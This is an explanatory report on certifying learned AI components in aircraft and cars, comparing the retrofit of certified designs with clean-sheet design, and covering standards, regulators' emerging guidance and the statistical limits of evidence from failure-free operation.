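# Bringing learned autonomy into safety-critical systems: adding it to certified designs or designing anew

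## What are the two paths, and what must be proved on each?

Failures in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars, medical devices, railway signals and nuclear plants, can kill people. Engineers traditionally write the software for these systems from explicit requirements, and regulators wrote their rules with that practice in mind. With machine learning, developers instead train a component, such as a neural network, on examples, so its behaviour comes from the data rather than from a written specification. Anyone who wants to use such a component in an aircraft or a car can either add it to a design that regulators have already approved or design the whole vehicle anew.

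Merlin, a company in Boston, is adding an automatic flying system to a certified aircraft, the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common in regional cargo work. The original model was certified in 1985, according to the data sheet from the European aviation regulator, EASA (2025). *Civil & Military Certification Programs*, by Merlin's certification manager (Trank, 2024), lists the additions as servos that move the elevator, ailerons, rudder and power lever, sensors on the flaps and trim, and software that flies, navigates and handles the radio. The conventional flight controls stay. Merlin plans to offer the system under supplemental type certificates (STCs), each of which approves a major change to an aircraft type that is already certified. According to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, the system will start as an aid for reduced crews, and flight with no pilot on board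 might come later.

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, chose to design anew. Its Generation 6 is an electric air taxi that takes off vertically, seats four passengers and has no pilot on board. New Atlas reported the aircraft's first flight in December 2025. According to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking New Ground* (2026), it will fly predefined routes with supervisors on the ground.

Merlin's programme uses incremental insertion, which means adding a new function to a system already certified and in service. Wisk's uses clean-sheet design, which means designing the whole vehicle anew and assuming autonomy from the start.

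### What certification demands

In certification, a regulator decides whether a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. For an aircraft, engineers list what each system must do, work out what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned, and classify the effects by severity: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. More severe failures must be rarer. On an airliner, the limits are about one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, one per ten million for hazardous ones and one per hundred thousand for major ones. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so no test programme can measure the catastrophic failure rate directly. Engineers instead use component data and analysis of how failures combine to argue that a design meets the limit.

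Smaller aircraft have somewhat easier targets. Reliable Robotics is developing another automatic flying system for the Caravan. Its head, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the US business-aviation association, that the hard part was getting from a prototype that fails once in 100 missions to a system certifiable at one failure in 100 million hours.

Rates of this kind work well for parts that wear out but poorly for software. A pump fails at random, and a laboratory can estimate how many hours it is likely to run first. A programming error is in the code from the first day and causes trouble whenever a particular input arrives. Regulators therefore ask for rigour in development instead of a measured rate. The design assurance level (DAL) sets how much rigour is needed, from level A, where failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level required also depends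 on the kind of operation. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) plan for bringing AI into aircraft, level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could lead to loss of control.

The certification basis is the set of rules that a particular design must meet. For Merlin's Caravan it is Part 23, the rule for smaller aeroplanes, in the version called Amendment 23-64. The rule can be quite general, requiring that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of its failures to an acceptable level. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets the rule. For airborne software the accepted method is DO-178C, an industry standard that lists development and testing objectives. Pages, an engineer working on Merlin's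 certification, planned to use DO-178C for all of the software except the machine-learned part, where he saw several limitations (*Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ*, 2024).

Where no accepted method exists, the regulator and the developer can work one out in a document called an issue paper. Merlin and New Zealand's civil aviation authority have done so for the learned part of the radio system. According to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, Merlin describes the result as agreement on the evidence the regulator will require. Merlin still has to win approval on the basis of that evidence.

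A standard such as DO-178C prescribes what developers must do but doesn't explain why doing it makes the aircraft safe. A safety case makes that argument explicit. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) describe the general form, which they call an assurance case, in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA. A top claim, for instance that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rests on narrower claims, each with its own evidence, and the argument explains how the narrower claims together support the top one. By their standard, a case is finished only when its makers are so sure they have considered every hazard and objection that no new information would change the verdict. They think this is credible only where both the system and its surroundings behave predictably. Air flowing over a wing meets that condition, which is much harder to meet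 with a neural network that processes camera images.

### Who checks, and when

Aviation regulators check a product before it enters service. Trank lists three FAA certificates, which cover design (the type certificate), production and airworthiness. Many medical devices likewise need a regulator's clearance or approval before sale.

US law treats cars differently. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the federal regulator enforces the standards afterwards through tests, investigations and recalls. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no general test of whether software can drive. Some states also require permits for driverless cars. A robotaxi company can therefore put its cars on public roads without the kind of federal design review that an aircraft developer must pass, and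 much of the public evidence about its safety is service history, the record of the system in real use. Comparisons between cars and aircraft have to allow for the fact that regulators review most of an aircraft developer's evidence, but not most of a car developer's, before the first paying passenger boards.

Military approval works differently. Trank explains that the US Air Force can accept an aircraft that does not comply with a criterion if the responsible authority accepts the risk, and that some experimental programmes need no certification basis. Merlin is also adapting its system for military transports. The company can learn a great deal from flights under such an approval, but they do not show that the system meets civil rules.

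### Learned and learning AI

The FAA divides AI in aircraft by whether it changes after installation. "Learned" AI finishes training before use, so the version that flies is the one engineers assessed. A learned component is therefore a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and does not change in use. "Learning" AI keeps changing in operation, which raises a separate and harder problem. Nobody can examine each version in advance, so a regulator would have to approve the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a subject for research and expects that it may need new regulations.

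A developer can still improve a learned component. In *Why Aviation Is the Hardest Physical AI Problem*, Merlin's chief executive, George (2026), writes that every flight "expands the training set". The component remains learned AI as long as the company retrains it on the ground and puts each new version through safety assurance before it flies, which the FAA requires. Safety assurance therefore limits how quickly developers can release updates.

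Developers can also keep machine learning off the aircraft entirely. NBAA describes some who use it to help design conventional algorithms, which then run on the aircraft. Rose says of his own product, "We don't use AI on the airplane."

### Three choices inside the word "incremental"

Rose calls his company's approach incremental, and the FAA recommends an incremental approach to AI, yet they are talking about different things. The word covers at least three decisions, and a developer can be bold in one and cautious in another:

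- how much of the platform is new;
- how much authority the automated system has at first, meaning how far it can act without a person or another system confirming or overriding it;
- how wide its operational design domain (ODD) is, meaning the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

The table shows what four developers chose. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. The Tesla entry refers to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system the company sells to car owners.

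| Developer | Newness of the platform | Authority at first | ODD | What is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Low: an existing Caravan with added servos, sensors and computers | Flies from takeoff to touchdown with a pilot on board | Starts with one small aircraft type | Speech and language processing for air traffic control radio |
| Wisk | High: new airframe, electric propulsion and ground station | No pilot on board; ground supervisors can send new commands | Narrow: predefined routes | Nothing, by the company's account |
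| Waymo | Low: production-based vehicles with added sensors and computers | Drives with no human driver | Narrow: mapped areas of particular cities | Perception, prediction and much of the planning |
| Tesla | Low: the company's ordinary production cars | Steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision | Wide: most public roads where Tesla offers the system | Most of the chain from camera image to steering and speed |

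Each project in the table is cautious in at least one of the three choices. Waymo gave its system full authority but confined it to areas the company had mapped. Tesla allowed its system on almost any road but kept a human driver responsible. Even Wisk, which has the newest machine of the four, limits itself to fixed routes. The claim that "the incremental path is safer" therefore means little unless the speaker says which of the three choices it refers to.

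The FAA's advice on authority and the severity of failure is to start with functions whose failure would be minor and move to more critical ones as experience grows. Pages similarly recommends starting at levels C and D. A developer can follow this advice as easily in a new aircraft as in an old one, so it is not a reason to prefer retrofitting.

The last column, which rests largely on the companies' own statements, complicates the opening contrast. Wisk's *Autonomy, explained* states that its autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning" and describes decision software that follows set procedures and gives deterministic results. Merlin's retrofit does contain a learned component, which has some influence over the flight because the communication system can turn a spoken heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the flight-control system. Reliable Robotics is modifying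 the same aircraft type but puts no learned component on board. Comparing Merlin with Wisk can therefore show something about old and new aircraft, but not how the same learned component would fare in each.

### The two claims

Supporters of insertion argue that a new design would discard useful evidence, such as the Caravan's approved design and decades of service. If the new equipment connects to the rest of the aircraft only at a few known points, engineers can concentrate their analysis there and attribute any new hazard to the addition. Pages describes the learned component as only one part of a larger system, and developers can build the rest by established methods. A person also remains as backup. In the Reliable Robotics plan that AIN (2022) reported, the autopilot stays engaged from taxi to rollout and a single pilot on board handles abnormal procedures. On this view, the main remaining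 obstacle is approval. Runway Girl Network (2026) printed a remark to this effect about Merlin's system: "The limiter isn't tech, it's certification and trust."

The opposing claim is that the old evidence relies on a human pilot being able to take over. Alves and colleagues point out that the safety assessment of a conventional autopilot assumes it is safe to disconnect it and return control to the pilot. Such an autopilot can be fail-stop, meaning that it only has to stop when something goes wrong. If the pilot is absent or busy with a cockpit fire, the automation must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working through the fault. They cite Air France flight 447, lost in 2009 after ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, as a sign that handing control back may be less safe than assumed, even with a full crew.

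Removing the pilot as a fallback also means the device must be more reliable. If a device fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of failing during *t* hours is about λ*t* when λ*t* is small. Analysts often count only the few minutes around landing in which a failure would be critical, because the pilot can take over at other times. If nobody can take over, the whole flight counts. Going from three minutes to three hours multiplies the chance of failure by sixty, so the device's failure rate must be sixty times lower to keep the risk the same.

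Cindy Comer, who leads certification at Wisk and used to work at Merlin, told FLYING that anyone retrofitting an aircraft needs the original designers' safety data and assumptions, which are hard to obtain, especially for an older type. She said Wisk wants to avoid having to re-examine its own assumptions later. Comer's job gives her an interest in making this argument, but Merlin concedes part of it. According to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026), Merlin has warned investors that it needs technical data, and sometimes source code, that only the manufacturer holds, and that a manufacturer who sees Merlin as a competitor could withhold it.

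None of this proves that a new design is necessary. Alves and colleagues were writing about reduced crews in general, and their main remedy is a separate monitor that continuously checks the flight against a model of safe behaviour. A developer could in principle add such a monitor to an existing aircraft. A new design also has disadvantages. Wisk's has no service history, and Comer acknowledges that the company must test a ground station, a supervisor's role and other functions that its piloted rivals do not have.

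The two sides disagree about what to do as the pilot loses authority. Most of what engineers once proved about the Caravan still holds while an attentive pilot can take over at any moment. As the pilot's role shrinks, more of that proof depends on a pilot who is no longer there to take over, and somebody has to find each place where engineers assumed one. Supporters of adding autonomy to the certified design believe they can find and repair those places one by one, in an aircraft that someone else designed forty years ago. Supporters of a new design doubt this and would rather write the assumptions themselves.

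## Where do certification rules fail for learned components, and what is replacing them?

The same development standards apply to a neural network that finds the runway, whether it is installed in a forty-year-old Cessna Caravan or a new air taxi. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, DO-178C the software, and DO-254 the electronic hardware. ARP4761 covers the safety assessment that gives each function its design assurance level. All four are based on the assumption that people designed the product and can explain why each piece of it is there, which nobody can do for a learned component.

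### One requirement on its way down

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) takes such a component through the process. The FAA sponsored this GE study but did not adopt it as policy. The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and steers through the autopilot. Losing the steering, or steering wrongly, could be catastrophic, so the system gets level A.

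Under ARP4754, engineers start with what the aircraft must do and assign those functions to systems, then to items of software and hardware. DO-178C covers the software. High-level requirements specify what the program must do, and low-level requirements specify how, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Engineers link each requirement to the higher one it helps meet, and reviewers check that the lower requirements together satisfy the higher one. The table compares an invented conventional design with a learned one whose requirements follow those of Paul and colleagues.

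| Level | Conventional design | Learned design |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Stay on the centreline after touchdown | The same |
| System | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline | The same |
| High-level software | Compute that angle from each camera image | Compute that angle from each image that passes an input filter |
| Low-level software | Find the painted lines by their contrast, fit a straight line to them, work out the angle from its slope | Include in the training data all known variations that can affect the output |
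| Code | Statements that each carry out one of those steps | A short loop of multiplications and additions, plus the numbers that training produced |
| Test | Check each step alone, then the whole | Check the whole on images kept out of training |

The two designs differ in their low-level requirements. In the learned design, these specify which pictures to collect for training, and training produces the mapping from pixels to an angle. An engineer can trace a wrong angle from the conventional program to either the line-finding or the line-fitting. With the network, the engineer can add pictures, retrain it and see whether the result improves.

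In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA describes these links as broken. The learned algorithm replaces the low-level requirements, and no designer can derive it from the higher-level requirements or show that it covers them. The network in the runway study is tiny by current standards. Its input is a photograph shrunk to 128 brightness values, which pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 artificial neurons to two outputs. The network has about 2,300 learned numbers, nearly all of them multipliers called weights. An inspector could read them all in an afternoon without being able to tell which ones respond to the edge of the runway.

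The FAA calls the roadmap a living document but does not seem to have published a second version. Paul and colleagues still cited Version I in July 2026.

### Full coverage from one photograph

DO-178C guards against code that no requirement calls for by measuring structural coverage. A tool records which parts of the program run during the tests, which testers write from the requirements. At level C the tests must reach every statement. At level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the conventional runway program has a branch for overexposed images and no test enters it, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

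Structural coverage provides very little information about a neural network, because the code is so simple. For each neuron, the program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. Processing one photograph executes every statement. It will almost certainly also produce both outcomes of the check for a negative sum, the only interesting decision in the code, since some of the 32 sums in the middle layers will be negative and others positive. That decision contains a single condition, so even the level A criterion is satisfied. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, likewise observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 percent coverage.

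A useless network with random weights gets the same complete coverage from the same photograph as a good network does. The combination of positive and negative sums across the neurons varies from image to image. Thirty-two neurons allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Many of those can never occur, but one photograph tests only one.

Researchers have proposed measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) cites studies in which neuron counts did not cover a network's behaviour as line counts do for ordinary programs. It is therefore still unclear how much testing is enough.

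### Failures with no broken part

Failure mode and effects analysis runs into the same difficulty. Engineers list a system's parts, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the aircraft. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Apart from hardware faults, a weight in a neural network has no failures like these. The network can mistake a taxiway for the runway even when every weight multiplies correctly, so engineers looking for a broken part would find none. The FAA warns that the abnormal behaviour of a learned component may not be "identified, or even identifiable".

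Luettig and colleagues give the example of a network required to recognise an object with 98 percent probability. Even if a test confirms that it does, the safety assessment has to deal with the other 2 percent, and with images unlike any in the test. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but how to do this for a learned component is still a research problem. The component's performance can also get worse without any fault in the design or the equipment, because the surroundings have changed since training.

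The runway data show how much errors can vary between conditions. All of the roughly 206,000 images came from a flight simulator, with a simulated Caravan on a single runway in Washington State. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 at night (lower is better). Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together reduced the night score to 15.7, which was still four to six times the scores in the other conditions. Nothing had failed in any of these runs, and a single error rate for all conditions would hide the difference.

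Paul and colleagues respond by broadening the definition of failure. They accept that it is normal for a neural network to occasionally give a wrong answer to an ordinary image, but they count that error as a failure condition whenever it could contribute to a hazard at a higher level of the system.

### What still fits

The highest-level certification rules remain almost unchanged. The FAA expects its general rules on intended function and the effects of failure, which it calls performance-based, to be adequate for learned components, as they were for software when it was new. Retrofits are not exempt from these rules, because an aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again to add AI.

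System-level hazard analysis also works for learned components, because it starts from effects. Wrong steering at 100 knots is equally dangerous whether a person wrote the algorithm or training produced it. The FAA treats the trained model as a mathematical function. Engineers can use conventional methods to check that the program running on the aircraft's computer reproduces that function faithfully, but they need new methods to show that it is the right function.

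Aviation also has experience with probabilistic performance. Luettig and colleagues point to European all-weather rules, which accept at least 46 successful test approaches as one way to show that guidance equipment works. If none fails, 46 approaches support a success rate of about 95 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The same rules limit the probability of touching down too close to the runway threshold to one in a million, and 46 approaches are far too few to show that. Engineers can fill that gap with physical models of wind, radio beams and aircraft motion, but they have no comparable model of how a neural network errs on photographs.

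Hardware is one place where the choice of path makes a practical difference. Luettig and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- A small network can run on avionics that already have approval. The hardware evidence stays valid, but computing power is limited.
- A special AI chip inside a shared avionics module means certifying the module again, typically at level A.
- A separate box on a data bus needs only the level of its own function, and the old module can block harmful commands from it.

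The separate box suits a retrofit because the developer would prefer to leave the approved equipment unchanged. The designer of a new aircraft can also use one, but has less approved equipment to preserve.

### Why level D is within reach

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tested how far DO-178C could be applied without amendment. They built a network that finds airport signs in camera images and imagined three products that would all use this same network. The first reads the signs aloud to a pilot, which justifies level D. The second brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a warning, which they put at level C. The third guides an aircraft with no pilot and would need level B or A.

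They went through the eleven development and verification objectives that apply at level D. Their main method was to treat the training images as part of the high-level requirements, so that reviewers could check the images against the written requirements as they would check text. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements being tested, which let reviewers quickly see whether a requirement had no tests. About 500 images, covering four airports, came from a flight simulator, and they held out 30 percent of these for testing. About 50 real frames came from cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision on the combined test images exceeded 99 percent, above the required 95 percent.

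Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every necessary objective at level D, but their demonstration does not fully support this. The network ran on a PC, and they set aside three objectives, on software architecture and the aircraft's own computer, because machine learning changes nothing there. They met two more automatically by using one set of requirements for both system and software. They also tested the network on only 50 real images, which is too few. Even if it had got all 50 right, its true success rate could still plausibly be 94 percent, which would fail the requirement. The real-image test should be treated only as a demonstration of the concept, which is how they present it.

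Learned components can attain level D largely because the demands for low-level requirements and structural coverage, which trained networks cannot satisfy, begin at level C. For level C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues were still evaluating substitutes, such as pairing dissimilar networks so that each needs only level D, or raising an alarm when neurons respond outside the range recorded in testing.

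DO-178C therefore applies the same way to old and new aircraft, but what it allows in practice depends heavily on the component's authority. A sign reader at level D could go into a Caravan or a new air taxi, as long as a pilot is looking out of the window. Without a pilot, the same network needs evidence that the workflow cannot supply. Wisk avoids this problem in its pilotless aircraft, which it says uses no machine learning.

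### Europe's answer: assure the learning

EASA wants to fill the gap with evidence about the learning itself, which it calls learning assurance. Developers must show, with enough confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the resulting component performs as required and copes with new or disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues set out the objectives from EASA's Concept Paper of March 2024, a guidance document for early applicants. Applied to the runway network, the main ones would work like this:

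- **Data:** developers define the operational design domain, then show that the training, validation and test images represent it, carry correct labels and leave no critical gaps. One simulated runway would fail here unless the system was only ever meant for that runway.
- **Generalisation:** they put numerical limits on how far performance may fall on images that the network has never met.
- **Robustness:** they test noise, small disturbances and adverse conditions, such as glare or a dirty lens.
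- **Traceability:** they keep records that connect each version of the network to the raw data and the training run behind it.
- **Transfer:** they show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

The generalisation objective is the most mathematical. Suppose developers count an estimated angle as wrong when it misses by more than a set tolerance. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of test images. The runway study had 26,396 test images, so the margin at 99 percent confidence is 0.9 percentage points.

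The formula assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same population as the images the aircraft will encounter. Consecutive images taken one second apart from a moving aircraft look much alike, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of images. The margin also holds only for further images of the same simulated runway. The guarantee therefore depends on showing that the data meet the formula's assumptions, which is mostly a matter of engineering judgement.

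Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's guidance to a small system that recognises which lamps are connected to an aircraft's lighting. They could show that the test data had not been used in training, but they had no reliable method for showing that the data reflected the whole operating domain. They also found that the number of objectives hardly changed between level A and level D, and that many objectives were written for systems with a human user, which this one does not have.

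Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance will initially allow only components that finish supervised training (learning from labelled examples) before use, and none at level A or B. These limits apply even when the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

### What Europe has put into rules

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) classifies uses of AI by the human's role. Level 0 covers information processing with no link to a decision. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

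EASA published the first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are its response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk AI the agency has to translate into aviation terms. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal was due to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. For now, applicants negotiate special conditions with EASA based on the concept papers.

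Level 3 has only draft guidance. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends to operations where the human is remote or absent, and it adds reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts. The developer of a pilotless aircraft can learn from it what EASA is likely to ask, but it is not an accepted means of compliance.

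EASA is thus writing rules for systems that assist pilots before rules for systems that replace them. That order favours Merlin's first product over a learned version of Wisk's aircraft, but it would equally favour a new aircraft with a pilot. EASA expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", but it is referring to decision support and data analysis, not the age of the airframe.

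### The standard that is still a draft

For ordinary software, the American and European regulators both accept the DO-178C standard. The planned equivalent for machine learning is a single text with two names, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on it since 2019.

Its central idea is to draw a boundary around a machine learning constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers follow new objectives on data, training and verification inside the boundary, and continue to use ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 outside it. This is convenient for a retrofit because the rest of the aircraft already has its certification evidence, but designers of a new aircraft can draw the same boundary.

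The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue of the standard to supervised learning completed before use, at assurance level C or below. That would exclude the GE runway system, because its hazard analysis gives a higher level. In 2024, the FAA estimated that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might take three to five years.

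Publication has also slipped. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Both regulators have reservations about the draft. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the European rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants requirements and evidence on measurable properties of the finished network: how closely its outputs match the expected ones, how large an error to expect and with what confidence, how much a small change in input alters the result, and how it behaves outside its intended domain. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a poor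 network. But measurements cover only the inputs somebody tested, so a regulator has good reason to want evidence about both the process and the network.

### America's answer: argue each case

The FAA has started with individual projects for low-risk uses. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network, at level D, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded in an issue paper how that evidence could show compliance. The case is easier than it looks because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Engineers can use that algorithm to compute the right altitude for as many test cases as they want, but they have no such reference for runway photographs.

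For cases where the usual standards do not apply, the FAA and NASA are exploring the Overarching Properties. These replace a list of prescribed activities with three claims that a developer must argue for:

- **intent:** the behaviour that the developer has defined is the behaviour that people want;
- **correctness:** the product behaves as defined, under foreseeable operating conditions;
- **innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

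Paul and colleagues wrote such arguments for a neural network behind a filter that rejects abnormal images. For intent, they require training data that suit the foreseeable conditions. For correctness, they require a final check on a second set of data that the developers never see, because developers who had seen it might tune the network to pass.

Paul and colleagues had the most trouble with innocuity, which the FAA also regards as the largest challenge. In ordinary software, coverage analysis exposes code that serves no requirement. In a network, no one can trace individual parts to the requirements they serve. Paul and colleagues therefore have developers list every failure condition of the component and show that each is addressed by a requirement, either on the component itself or on equipment that uses its output. If the list is complete, no harmful part can remain.

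The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote is hard to prove for a system that works in the real world. Their remedy for wrong angles also has a gap. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, but three networks with the same training could agree on the same wrong angle, and then there would be no announcement. Luettig and colleagues raise this concern about redundant networks in general, because nobody has shown how to guarantee that they fail independently. In one of the two GE scenarios, there is also no human to act on the announcement. Paul and colleagues offer the triple arrangement as a simple illustration of the method, and they leave open how to recognise abnormal images, estimate failure probabilities and test whether data are representative.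 These are largely the same questions that cannot be answered under the conventional standards.

The method suits both adding a learned component to a certified design and designing anew. Developers can use the Overarching Properties for the learned component and conventional standards for everything around it, whether the evidence for those surrounding parts is decades old or new. But approval is uncertain, because the regulator must first agree to the form of the argument, and a developer may spend a great deal on an argument that the regulator rejects.

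### Cars: four standards and a UN draft

Road-vehicle engineers have divided the problem among several standards. In the United States these are voluntary and separate from the FMVSS.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Like the aviation process, it requires traceable requirements and structural coverage, and it has the same trouble with learned components. It gives some advantage to existing designs, because engineers may take credit for parts with a good service record and may limit their analysis of a modified design to what the change affects. But the required rigour depends partly on how easily a driver could control the situation, so once there is no driver, engineers have to redo every rating that depended on one.

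ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. A camera system may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. A list of broken parts leaves out such errors, which matter equally in converted and new cars. Developers search for conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk from those they find, and test for others they have not thought of.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. It covers data selection and checking, training, the safety argument, and monitoring in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step short of a full international standard.

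UL 4600 uses a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many hazards and objections for developers to address, but sets no fixed road test or pass mark. UL 4600 suits systems with full authority because the safety argument cannot rely on a driver. It applies equally to production cars with added sensors and purpose-built robotaxis.

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under UN regulations. Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. A much broader draft regulation on automated driving systems would require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. It would apply to both converted production cars and purpose-built vehicles. WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations, planned to vote on the draft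 in June 2026. If it passed then, countries would have six months to object, so it could take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest.

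## How much can accident-free operation prove?

The draft UN regulation and ISO 26262 both make some use of a system's service record. Such records are tempting evidence for a learned component because engineers can count its failures even when they cannot explain them. How much a clean record proves depends on how rare the failure is supposed to be.

### Three divided by the failure rate

If a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in every hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours, its probability of running for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. When that probability is 5%, an assessor who has seen *n* failure-free hours can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, because a system with a rate of *p* or higher would run that long without failing at most 5% of the time. Solving e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 20 / *p*, or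 about 3/*p*. The same formula works for miles or trips, and any failure during the test increases the amount of testing needed.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that a driverless car does better would take 275 million miles without a death. The table's road figures use their imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Its aircraft figures use the airliner limits on failure rates and an invented fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year.

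| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reported road injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles | About two months |
| Fewer road deaths than human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| Major aircraft failures below one per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 1.5 years |
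| Hazardous failures below one per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 150 years |
| Catastrophic failures below one per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 15,000 years |

A clean record can therefore prove quite a lot about injuries and major failures, but almost nothing about the catastrophic failures that matter most in certification. Even the 12.5 years for road deaths is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as the average driver would get through that period without a death only 5% of the time, and cars ten times safer would still have at least one death about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

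### Ways round the number

Two papers from 1993 made the general argument about software, well before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so ten thousand copies running continuously would take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure.

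Fixing each fault as it appears makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using published data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in a military command system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

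Hardware engineers can estimate a system's failure probability without testing the whole system. They test cheap parts separately, put several in parallel and multiply their small failure probabilities. This doesn't work for software, because programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often they fail together would take as much testing as measuring how often the whole system fails.

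A developer's past successes don't add much evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *n* products built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of failure, even assuming it resembles the old ones.

They also give a rule for an observer with no prior opinion about a system. After it has run for a time *t* without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* without failing. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours first, or have strong reasons to trust the system before the test.

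Aviation regulators judge how rigorously software was developed rather than asking for statistical evidence of its failure rate. For software-based protection systems in nuclear plants, Britain's regulator asks for evidence of good engineering practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistics because each protection system is only one of several layers, so no single system needs an extremely low failure rate.

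### A smaller claim

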